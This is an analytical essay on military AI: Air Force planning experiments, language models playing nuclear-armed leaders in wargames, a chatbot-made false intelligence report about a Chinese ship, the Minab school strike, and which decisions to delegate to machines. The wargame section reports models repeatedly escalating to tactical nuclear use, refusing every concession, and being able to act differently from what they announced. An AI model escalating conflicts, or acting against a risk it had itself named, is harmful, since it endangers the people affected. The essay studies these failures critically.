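The tools tested in a September 2025 US Air Force experiment give the best public view of a more recent planner. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), they started with about 20 pages of briefing material, from the commander's intentions to spreadsheets giving each missile's chance of defeating a target. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance so that its software could use them. Operators then posed a problem, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

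In under a minute, the software combined routes, fuel, timing and risk into several plans. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each requiring different refuelling and different protection from air defences. The operators treated the results as drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of them "about 80% solutions". Generating these plans was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making an executable plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

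### What the Air Force measured

That experiment was the third in a 2025 series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. After the first, in April, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding errors. Six companies and one military team supplied the software for each of the next two experiments.

| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
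|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons and aircraft for given targets | Plan operations across air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum |
| People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Workable plans, people | No figure published | 48 percent |
| Workable plans, software | "On par" with people; one tool at 70 percent | 97 percent for the best tool |

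The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the accuracy of the software in DASH-2 "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the project, told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He described the errors as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that some plans proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

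Both statements can be true, because "on par" doesn't indicate how good the people's plans were. If 70 percent of plans were workable on both sides, three human plans would include about one bad one, while ten machine plans would include three because there are more of them. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. If 30 percent were unworkable, each company would have produced about 90 bad solutions per problem. The department also said that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool from 70 percent to over 90, but it projected that figure rather than measuring it in the experiment.

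The eight seconds don't include the time a person needs to check the plans. Suppose an officer needs two minutes per plan and 70 percent are workable. Checking all ten would take her 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. If she stops at the first workable plan, she needs about 1.4 checks on average (1/0.7) and finishes in roughly three minutes. That still saves a lot of time, but she never looks at most of the alternatives. This estimate also assumes that she recognises every bad plan. If she misses half of them, about 18 percent of the plans she accepts will be unworkable.

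The 97 and 48 percent figures from DASH-3 compare the best tool with people in general. A tool can come first partly by luck. If seven equally good tools each produced 20 plans, and each plan had an 80 percent chance of being workable, the top tool would score about 91 percent on average. Luck can't explain most of a gap this wide, but Ohlund's caveats explain more of it than luck does. The organisers chose unfamiliar problems, put the participants under stress and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. A trained staff working on its usual problems would probably do better than 48 percent.

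Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning output that a model has made up. But a plan to send an infrared-guided missile into cloud wouldn't count as a hallucination, because the missile is real and the error is ignoring the weather. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The mistake General Claude described may therefore have had little chance to recur.

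DASH-3 is decent evidence that software can give an overloaded crew a useful first draft. But the crew was overloaded because it didn't know the subject, which also made it less able to spot a subtle error in the draft. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, prefers narrow uses in which operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like. Following his advice would mean giving up some of the largest gains in speed and quality, but it would limit the software to tasks where its users can catch its mistakes.

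### Language models in simulated crises

Experts can usually agree on whether a missile works in cloud. They can't test in the same way whether a government should escalate a crisis, so researchers have watched what language models do in games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies. Rivera et al. (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth et al. (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. How the researchers framed the scenario also strongly affected the models.

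Payne, of King's College London, wanted longer games in which reputation could matter, so he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random "accident" occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

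Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

These percentages don't predict how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a general. The models were playing leaders in a contest that always produced a winner, whereas a military staff asks a model for options, which a person then weighs. Payne also had no human players for comparison. Nuclear use should be a reserved decision, one that rules require a person to make, regardless of what the machine advises.

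The games are more informative about what can change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The samples are small (17 percent is one game in six), and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Still, a command could test its own planner by presenting one crisis 50 times with a deadline and 50 times without, and seeing how often the top recommendation changes. If it changes often, an officer who types "we must answer by noon" may be altering the advice without knowing it.

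The games also show that a model can identify a danger and then disregard it. In one, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated bluffs "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike". It then predicted that the opponent would only threaten to strike, and the opponent struck. An officer who sees a risk listed in a machine-made plan shouldn't assume that the plan allows for it. She can ask whether any unit, route or timing would be different if the risk weren't listed. If none would, the plan doesn't address the risk.

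### Asking a machine to confirm a suspicion

Analysis can mislead even when every item in it is accurate. Andrew Moore, a former Google executive, became Central Command's first adviser on AI in 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet, relays an example he gave in an interview. The outlet has an obvious interest in American mistakes, but the reasoning in the example doesn't depend on who repeats it.

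In one example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military purpose. He asks an AI system for evidence that supports his suspicion instead of testing it. The system returns 15,000 supporting items in seconds. The house may still be the wrong target, even though the system did exactly what he asked.

The article adds that many of the 15,000 items may go back to a single source. Suppose one in ten houses that attract this kind of suspicion is military. A report that is three times as likely to appear for a military house as for a civilian one raises the probability that the house is military from 10 to 25 percent. Three independent reports of the same strength raise it to 75 percent. But if all the reports repeat one intercepted phone call, the probability stays at 25 percent, whether there are three reports or 15,000.

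Even items with separate sources may prove little, because a large database contains something suspicious about almost any address. An analyst can check for this by running the same query on a randomly chosen house in the same district. If the system returns 14,000 items for that house, the 15,000 it returned for the original one are almost worthless as evidence.

A search for contrary evidence should begin with a specific innocent explanation. If the pickup belongs to a builder, it should spend its days at building sites, and drone footage from last week may show whether it did. Ideally, someone other than the person who raised the suspicion does this search. The analyst should then compare how many independent sources support each explanation and how well each explanation predicted something that nobody had yet looked up. Comparing the amount of evidence on each side won't help, since a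 system told to find innocent explanations can probably produce thousands of those too.

### A Chinese ship and a false report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to Ynet's retelling, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They called off the operation after finding that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

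An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

That second use may have done as much damage as the first. Officers trust the standard format because they expect an analyst to have weighed the sources. A chatbot's guess is therefore easier to mistake for a finding in that format than in a chat window. Dwoskin found the same problem in Israeli intelligence reports.

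Many outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN, so their agreement adds no evidence. CNN had four anonymous sources. According to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, CNN's report didn't specify what the ship was carrying or where it was bound. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, though boarding the ship would certainly have been dangerous.

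People can make such mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. With AI, one person's error may reach a commander more quickly in a convincing form. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's report, adds that one source didn't consider the episode isolated. Some senior officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

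The remedy is to trace the important claims to the original records. Nobody has time to do this for every sentence, so an officer should first ask which claim would cancel the operation if it were false. For the ship, that was the claim about its cargo. Someone who knows about nuclear equipment could have read the manifest entry itself and checked whether the intercepts mentioned the same material. The report should also mark which statements come from a record and which a machine inferred, and any software that reformats the text must keep those marks.

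Tracing also offers some protection against deliberate deception. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that mixing public and secret data gives an enemy more ways to corrupt an analysis, for example with forged documents. An analyst who traces a claim to one anonymous web page has reason to doubt it, even if many secret reports appear beside it. No common American standard requires analysts to trace claims this way. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government verify AI-generated information under different rules, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

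### Choosing from a machine's list

A commander who picks one of three plans is limited to the options that whoever drew up the list chose to include. In COA-GPT, the instructions allowed only two commands. A unit could move to a point and attack anything on the way, or it could attack a particular enemy unit. It could not be told to wait, withdraw or watch. That suited a test in which the mission was to destroy the enemy. In a real headquarters, a commander who asked such a system for three plans would get three attacks, and might choose carefully among them without considering whether to attack at all.

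How software ranks plans can have the same effect. Suppose it finds four ways to deal with rocket launchers in a warehouse, ranks them by speed and shows only the three fastest.

| Option | Minutes until the strike | Expected civilian deaths | Shown to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Large bomb | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Small bomb | 15 | 3 | Yes |
| Wait and strike on the road outside town | 90 | 0 | No |

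The commander chooses the small bomb and believes it is the most careful option. She might have rejected the fourth plan anyway, since the launchers could fire during those 90 minutes. But that would have been her judgement about how much risk her own side should accept to spare three civilians, and the sorting rule settled the question instead. This is de facto delegation, even if she spends an hour comparing the three plans on the screen.

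Human staffs narrow the options too, and software could widen them. Ohlund argues that machines explore many plans and so keep options open as a situation develops. Ten plans can include one that a tired staff would have missed, but even 300 may be small variations on the same strike. More plans help only if they differ in ways the commander cares about. She can check this by having the software sort them again by civilian harm or by the risk to her own troops. If the same three plans still rank highest, the sorting rule made little difference.

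Sorting can't recover an option that the software never generated, so a few officers can write a rival plan before they see the machine's. The order matters because people who start from a draft tend to improve it instead of asking whether it answers the right question. Nguyen said that the AI gave her team "a solid starting point to build from", which saves time but also means that everyone starts from the same place.

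A small team could probably sketch a rival plan in about five minutes, since the DASH-2 staff wrote three in 16. Judging by the 48 percent in DASH-3, the rival plan may well be worse than the machine's, but it can still expose an assumption that all the machine's plans share. Writing one would rarely be worth the trouble for routine resupply, but it would have been for the Chinese ship, where a second team might have proposed following the vessel for a day while someone reread the manifest.

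## What went wrong in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Officials rechecked the report on the Chinese ship in time to call off the boarding, but nobody caught the older and simpler mistake that led to this strike. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

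### How Central Command prepared its strikes

Before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Central Command's version ran partly on Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's role as scanning and summarising documents. Two people familiar with the tools told the Post that planning that used to take weeks now kept pace with the fighting. The tools also helped assess each strike afterwards.

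US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's total was more than twice the daily average for that month. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published a list of which targets began as machine suggestions, so the similar figures don't establish that the software chose everything the missiles hit.

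Many of those targets had been in American files for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and planners had been preparing for a war with Iran for decades. They added hundreds more sites in the final weeks before the war. The number of strikes per hour therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent on a file. But an old file can be unsafe to rely on even if analysts spent many hours on it, because the site may have changed since then.

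Striking quickly didn't end the war either. In July Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly used up their list of Iranian targets, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war shows that a force can hit most of its targets before it achieves its aims. It doesn't refute the claim that the faster force wins, because it is only one war and a slower campaign might have gone worse.

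### The attack and the death toll

Teachers in Minab had begun to send children home because the war had started. One of them, Fooziyeh Zakeri, said that the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and a second less than a minute later. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, collected dozens of accounts, including hers, for its record of the strike. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, and according to some witnesses and news reports there were three missiles.

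The time between the missiles determines whether anyone could have stopped the later ones. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first hit the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents, which would have taken several minutes. But the school was already phoning parents before the attack, so the doctor may have confused two events. If Zakeri is right, nobody had time to assess the first hit and call off the second.

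Iranian state media reported 40 dead within hours of the strike, and later gave totals of 168 and at least 175. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the figure from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has since identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and counts at least 95 wounded. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

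The older figures still circulate. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited Iranian state media as saying the strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers. The 168 was probably an early count of all the dead, misreported as a count of the children.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, a new fence separated it from the base, three public entrances opened and the watchtowers came down, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The DIA's database still listed it as part of the base. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence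 staff was probably responsible for updating the entry.

The New York Times reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old. These didn't show the school, according to *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. Images that old would date from early 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted buildings and a football field. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or they showed these signs of a school and nobody recognised them. A newer image might have been enough in the first case, but in the second someone would also have had to examine it properly.

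In 2019, at least one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. The Decoder reports in its headline that the note identified a school, but The Free Press Journal describes only observations about modifications to the site. The difference matters because a note identifying a school should have removed the building from the target list, while a note about a modification such as a new wall would have been a reason to investigate.

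The same information was publicly available online. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how visible the school was online, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that staff had received repeated warnings from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If so, people dismissed a useful software warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. It would help to know how many other targets had the same warning. If nearly every old record had one, staff may have learned to click past it, and it would have given them little information about this building.

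The uncorrected record then went into Maven. NDTV, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials said the school was among the targets recommended for the first day. Planners had prioritised IRGC naval sites to stop Iran from responding, so a building labelled as one fitted their request. According to the available reports, the ranking worked as designed but relied on a false entry.

People still had to approve the target. American procedure calls for legal advisers to review each nomination and usually for a three-star commander to sign it, though nobody has said publicly who signed this one. A lawyer who saw only the DIA's label would have had no reason to object. An optional procedure, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but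 it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

Albergotti describes another check that could have caught the error. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The software can find small changes that a person would miss, but it runs only if a person is already suspicious. At Minab, reviewers who saw nothing odd would have been the least likely to request the comparison, though they needed it most.

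Officials disagree about what they thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the building was an approved target listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The factory label and the tip could both have played a part. But if the tip prompted the strike, someone had recently made a decision about this particular site, and an old database entry explains less of what happened.

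### Did reliance on AI cause the strike?

In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who had built the target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or a web search could have revealed the school. That is a fair point about the software's capabilities, but Central Command was already using Maven and Claude, and the school stayed on the list. AI can catch such an error through a web search only if someone connects it to the web and tells it to check.

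Bloomberg's September investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Besides the old intelligence, they cited a rushed targeting process, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory information, according to The Free Press Journal. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

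David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said he believed that "it was a human that decided, and it was helped by AI with targeting" in the strike. NDTV doesn't report that he had seen the investigation. A person very likely did approve the strike, but a person still formally decides even when the decision has in practice been delegated to AI. His remark therefore doesn't establish whether the approver knew anything about the building beyond what was on the screen.

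One way to weigh these accounts is to ask of each failure whether the error would have got past it without AI.

| Failure | Would the error have passed without AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | Yes | The building changed use before Project Maven began in 2017 |
| Note in a separate tool | Yes | Nobody carried it over to the target database by hand |
| Bypassed warnings | Probably | Any staff can be in a hurry, though software makes a first day with 1,000 targets easier to attempt |
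| Maven's recommendation | Unclear | Human planners also wanted IRGC naval sites, but might have ranked this one lower |
| Human approval | Perhaps not | Reviewers who didn't expect Maven to find contradictions might have looked for them |

The last row is the main evidence that AI made the error more likely to get through, and it depends on anonymous accounts of what some staff believed. If those accounts are right, the March and September explanations are compatible. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each independently catch half of all wrong records. Then one wrong record in eight gets through. If each assumes the software has already checked the records and catches only a fifth of the wrong ones, about half get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). About four times as many errors then lead to a strike, even though the software corrupted no records.

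That calculation is optimistic about the human reviewers because it assumes they look at different evidence. If all three read the same database entry, the lawyer and the commander may catch no errors that the analyst missed. Half of the wrong records would then get through even if nobody trusted the software too much.

Staffing cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site before the strike, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, which also summarises Bloomberg. If comparing an old image of a target with a new one takes 30 minutes, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours. That is about 50 hours each for ten people, but more than twelve working weeks for one. The larger team could have made this check, but nothing published shows that it would have.

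The shortage of targeting staff also predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

One terrible mistake can't establish an error rate, but investigators could learn more from the Pentagon's records. They could take a random sample of the other first-day targets, establish what each site was, and compare the error rate for targets that Maven recommended with the rate for targets that planners chose without it. The two groups would need to contain similar types of targets, with records of similar age, since older records are wrong more often. Investigators could also check whether reviewers opened fewer source documents for Maven's recommendations.

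### Belgrade and Kunduz

Such errors also happened in two earlier American strikes, without this kind of software. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, and Just Security attributes the mistake to an outdated map. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. He also said an intelligence officer had doubted the target and phoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

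The 1999 Belgrade strike closely resembles the Minab strike. In both cases a record was out of date, someone inside the system had noticed a problem, and the reviewers who might have stopped the strike relied on the same poor data. Belgrade is strong evidence that such an error can pass without AI, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference in Iran, because the error may have become more likely once staff believed that software was checking for it.

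The attack on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was a different kind of failure. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people. The military had the hospital's correct location on its no-strike list, but the crew mistook the hospital for a building a few hundred metres away that they believed the Taliban held. General John Campbell, who then commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said that the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters a minute before firing, and that nobody there realised they matched an entry on the list.

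At Kunduz, a computer could have compared the coordinates with the no-strike list in a fraction of a second, without any AI, which is a good argument for automated checks. The same check would not have helped at Minab if the building's only entry listed it as a military site. Someone needed to question that record by looking at a recent image or searching for the school's name.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past mistakes "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which simply copies current tasks can speed up such errors. He also said militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

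### What officials have confirmed

The US government has confirmed little about the cause of the school attack. By June, according to Airwars, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on an IRGC base. President Trump, who had first suggested that Iran might be responsible, said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Cooper has confirmed that his command used AI in the campaign and says people make the final decisions. No official has publicly confirmed the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings or the misplaced trust in Maven.

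Those details also have fewer independent sources than the number of news stories suggests. Most outlets repeat CNN, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times or Bloomberg, and even these four may overlap. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times for the story of the 2019 note but says that the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg, so the two outlets may have published the same reporting. The anonymous officials also have their own interests, and may prefer to blame the DIA's data if they work at Central Command, or the people using Maven if they support the system.

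The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces hit the school, knew there was a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. It called the attack a war crime. Just Security's legal analysis agrees that the failure to verify the target broke the laws of war, but doubts that an error from an old database meets the intent standard in the International Criminal Court's treaty. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic.

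The disagreement depends partly on what commanders knew. Just Security suggests that a commander could be liable for consciously disregarding information that clearly showed a violation. The warnings CNN described would be important evidence if they reached the commander and concerned this building. A general warning that many records were old would be much weaker evidence.

The Pentagon probably knows how the mistake happened. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days". The formal inquiry began in March, and investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that by October the report had been nearly complete for several months, but that advisers to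 Defense Secretary Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Members of Congress drafted provisions to force the report's release.

The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished, almost nine months after the strike. Central Command released a redacted version of its earlier investigation less than seven months after the Kunduz strike.

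## Which decisions to hand over and which to reserve

No one has reported an order for Central Command's staff to let software choose which buildings to hit. By contrast, armed forces have openly let air-defence systems decide when to fire since the 1980s, under written rules.

### Aegis, Patriot and the horizon

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its missiles. The crew can set rules in advance about a threat's speed, height and direction, then switch on a mode in which Aegis fires at anything that matches them unless someone stops it. Patriot's auto-fire mode does much the same on land.

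Ships need such a mode because their radar can't see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. If the antenna is *h*₁ metres above the sea and the missile *h*₂ metres, that happens at a distance in kilometres of roughly:

*d* = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A ship's radar antenna 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at a height of 4 metres from about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in a little over 80 seconds, and at 700 metres a second, in about 35. The ship's own missile also needs time to reach its target, so an officer who spends 20 seconds checking may lose the chance to hit the faster missile.

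American policy accepts this case, within limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and three to approve it before use. It exempts weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against very fast or very numerous attacks. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may select only equipment as targets, not people. A fighter jet presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot inside, so that last limit would not protect the pilot.

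### What went wrong in 1988 and 2003

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them and sending a military identification code, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing and sending a civilian one. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The display didn't help, because the ship's large screens left out altitude and operators had to read it off smaller ones during a gun battle.

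In 2003 Patriot crews relied on their system when it was wrong. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The Tornado's transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, probably wasn't working. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

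Readings such as an aircraft's height or transponder code are usually easier to trust than a system's classification of an object, and a crew can be trained to treat the two differently. In the Vincennes case, Aegis correctly measured the height and received the code, while in the Patriot deaths the system misinterpreted what a moving object was. A military that studied only one of these cases would draw too broad a lesson, telling its crews to trust the system after the Vincennes or to doubt it after the Patriot deaths.

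Leaving the decision to Aegis also would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because the outcome would have depended on the system's firing rule. If an officer had configured it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within a set distance from Bandar Abbas, it might have shot down the same plane even with perfect data.

### When a human check is worth the delay

Whether to keep a human check depends on what the check prevents and what the delay costs. Let *q* be the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer catches in the time available, *H* the harm from one wrong attack, and *L* the average harm from waiting. The check is worth keeping if:

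*q* × *c* × *H* > *L*

Suppose that a 20-second check raises the chance of a missile hitting the ship by 10 percentage points, and that a hit would kill 30 sailors. Then *L* is 3 deaths. On the open sea, the system might be wrong once in 100 times, and the aircraft might have two people in it. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the check saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.01 lives on average, so the captain should hand the decision over. In a strait beside an airport, the system might be wrong once in ten times, and the aircraft might be an airliner carrying 290 people. The same check saves 14.5 lives on average, which is well worth the danger to the ship.

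These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out errors that reviewers add, as the Vincennes crew did. It still shows why automatic control of the same weapon on the same ship can be justified in one place and not in another, and what a command needs to know before it hands a decision over.

Time matters because it sets *L*. A short deadline favours the machine, though only if the enemy imposed it.

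Clutter, the number of harmless things in the area that resemble a target, raises *q*. According to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. With only 400 sorties, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been wrong. The panel thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which didn't occur in this war.

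An attack that nobody can undo makes *H* larger. If errors go unnoticed, the command never learns what *q* is and may go on using a figure from the supplier's tests.

Finally, *q* can change once an enemy learns the rule. If a ship spares every aircraft that sends a civilian code, a hostile pilot can send one. If it fires at everything flying low and fast, the enemy can use cheap decoys to make it empty its launchers before the real attack.

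### Four decisions

| | Missile interception at sea | Strike on a building | Ranking a target list | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Usually hours, sometimes minutes | Minutes to days | Possibly minutes |
| Clutter | Low far from air routes, high near an airport | High in a town | High, and spread over many records | Few real attacks, some false warnings |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | No | Yes, until someone acts on it | No |
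| Do errors show? | Usually soon | Perhaps after weeks, or never | Wrongly omitted targets rarely do | Too late |
| Can an enemy exploit the rule? | With decoys | By moving launchers or faking activity | By changing habits or planting data | By faking an attack |
| Who should decide? | The machine, within set limits | A person | The machine sorts, a person sets the rule | A person |

Interception is the best decision to delegate, but permission should expire when conditions change. A captain who switches on automatic fire in the open ocean should have to switch it off on entering a busy strait. The directive partly provides for this by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else to stop or get instructions from an operator.

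A strike on a building fails nearly every test for delegation. Launchers in a warehouse might leave within minutes, which is a good reason to act quickly, but nobody can undo the strike and an error may never come to light. The decision to strike should therefore stay reserved for a person. Cancelling a strike is different because a commander can usually reverse that decision the next day. Software can therefore have more freedom to stop attacks than to start them, provided that a person can overrule it when troops are in danger.

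Ranking targets is safe to hand over only if the commander chooses the sorting rule and the cut-off, and has someone check the targets below it. Reordering the list on the screen won't reveal targets that were left off. Suppose software ranks 1,000 possible targets and shows a commander the top 50. If analysts examine 60 of the remaining 950 at random and find none that belonged in the top group, they can be about 95 percent sure that no more than 5 percent of the 950 did, which could still be 47 targets. People who know how a system scores them can also change the data it uses. If changing phones often raises a man's score, as officers said of Lavender, a careful militant will keep his phone or give it to a neighbour.

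### Why nuclear use stays with people

Nuclear use is the hardest test of the time criterion. A president warned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to decide, and time alone would favor using a machine. But *H* is so large that even a tiny chance of a false warning outweighs what would be lost by waiting, particularly for a state whose submarines could still retaliate later.

In September 1983 Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. That reason came from his understanding of war, not from the satellite data. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alert.

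Several states reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and the United States and China have jointly affirmed that principle. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Congress stated as policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

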